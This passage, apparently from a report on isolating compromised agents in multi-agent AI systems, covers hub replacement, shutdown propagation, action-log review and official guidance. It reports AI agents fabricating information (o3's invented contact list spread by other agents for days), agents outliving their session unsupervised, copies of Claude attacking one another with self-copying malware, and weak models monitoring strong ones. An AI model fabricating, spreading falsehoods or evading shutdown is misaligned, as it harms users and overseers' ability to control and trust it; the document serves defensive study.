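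The replacement should preferably use a different language model, so that the same trick is less likely to work twice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites an evaluation of more than 350 models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Changing the model therefore reduces the risk of a shared weakness but doesn't remove it. The new model may also do the hub's work less well at first, so the operator should test it in advance.

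Partial restriction can keep a hub working during an investigation, but it has to cover whatever makes the hub dangerous. Staged restriction, as in the Ericsson design, contains a hub whose actions are dangerous. If the danger is in the hub's messages, the operator should instead block or review them and let the hub finish routine jobs that are easy to reverse.

Work that the hub has already delegated may also continue after the hub is stopped. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes agents that keep running, unsupervised, after the agent that started them has shut down. It recommends passing a shutdown automatically to all such agents and giving each one a time limit in case the signal doesn't arrive. If the hub is compromised, the operator would also have to cancel any permissions the hub had passed to other agents, since an accomplice could keep using them.

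### Reviewing past actions

Isolation prevents new harm but leaves earlier changes in place. Sharma and colleagues therefore add a review of past actions, which starts when a tool loses trust:

1. Search the action log for everything the tool changed or ran during a set period, by default the previous 72 hours.
2. List the equipment that those actions affected.
3. Follow the recorded dependencies from that equipment to the services that rely on it.
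4. Send the results to the operator and the other companies affected, so they can decide what to reverse.

In their example, the faulty antenna tool made 847 changes to 12 cells of the mobile network in 72 hours. These cells served three network slices, which are separate virtual networks sharing the same equipment. The operator can begin with the changes that matter most to those three slices and leave the rest of the network alone.

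The example averages about one change per cell per hour, so many changes probably replaced earlier ones. Restoring each cell to its last good settings may be easier than reversing 847 changes one by one. This is possible because the log records the values before and after each change.

Knowing when the attack began helps the operator decide which changes to reverse. If the tool was compromised six hours before detection and made changes at a steady rate, only about 71 of the 847 would be suspect, and reversing all of them would undo 66 hours of good work. If the attack began a week before detection, the default 72-hour search would miss more than half of it. The operator could start with those 72 hours and extend the search back until the tool's behaviour looks normal.

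The search also leaves out actions that only read data, so it wouldn't show that a compromised tool had copied confidential information. It starts from the tool's recorded actions, so it can miss what another agent did after believing a false message. To find those cases, the operator would need to log messages as well as actions and check what other agents had stored in memory. The log is complete only if nobody has tampered with it, so the researchers suggest signed entries for systems that face deliberate attacks.

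Even after a complete review, an operator can't reverse everything. The operator can restore a setting, but can't recall a payment that the recipient has already spent or make people forget private data. This is a reason to require approval before irreversible actions instead of relying on a review afterwards.

### What official guidance recommends

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, treats cascading failures mainly as unintentional errors that later agents accept. The report cites a study of a three-stage system in which a flawed plan at the first stage was the strongest predictor of failure, because later agents corrected few of the errors passed to them.

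The report's main remedy is to have agents exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text. For example, an agent booking a flight would see that the departure airport is missing and ask for it, whereas with free text it might guess. The report also recommends checking the final result against the user's original request, looking for anomalies between stages, using different language models, and saving checkpoints so that the system can return to its last good state.

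These measures would catch many accidents but would do less against an attacker, who can fill in every field with plausible false values. The report's advice on permissions and oversight is more relevant to a takeover. It recommends giving agents narrower permissions each time they delegate a task and checking authority again before every sensitive action. This repeated check closely resembles the one that contained the compromised validator. The report also recommends that human overseers be able to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and reverse its actions. OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of software security risks, takes a similar view of permissions. Safin and colleagues note that it counts giving an agent more capability or permission than it needs among the major risks of applications built on language models.

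The Australian report also describes a case where isolation came too late. In AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The operator banned o3 only after it had repeatedly spread false information for months.

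Banning o3 earlier might have prevented the incident, but once the file existed, the operator would have had to delete or label it as well as remove o3. The report recommends recording who created each shared file and on what evidence. These records would also help an operator find false information from a compromised agent.

A ban works only on the operator's own platform. If the compromised agent belongs to another company, the operator can block its messages and withdraw its access, but only its owner can shut it down. Companies whose agents work together therefore need to agree in advance who can restrict an agent and how quickly the owner must respond.

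### Which language models the tests covered

| Study | Language models that ran the agents |
|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Safin and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B |
| Peigné and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini |

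None of these models was among the strongest available in late 2026. Related experiments with newer models have tested how harm spreads or how agents respond to it, but not the isolation methods described here. Vaid's experiments on copied cheating included GPT-5.6 models and Claude Opus 5.5, and *AI Agents Can Infect Each Other* describes an Anthropic test in which copies of Claude with conflicting goals attacked one another with self-copying malware.

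Stronger models could change the results in either direction. They may be better at recognising bad instructions, but an attacker could also use them to write more convincing messages. He and colleagues found limited evidence that a weaker model can still monitor a stronger one. When GPT-4o ran the agents and Llama 3.1 8B filtered their messages, it caught 79–89% of the harmful ones, about the same as before. The gap between a small filter and the best current models is much larger than the gap in that test.

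The executor's list of permitted actions depends least on the language model, because the executor applies it without considering the agents' arguments. Being more persuasive doesn't directly help an attacker get past the list, but a more capable attacker might find a harmful combination of actions that the list allows individually.
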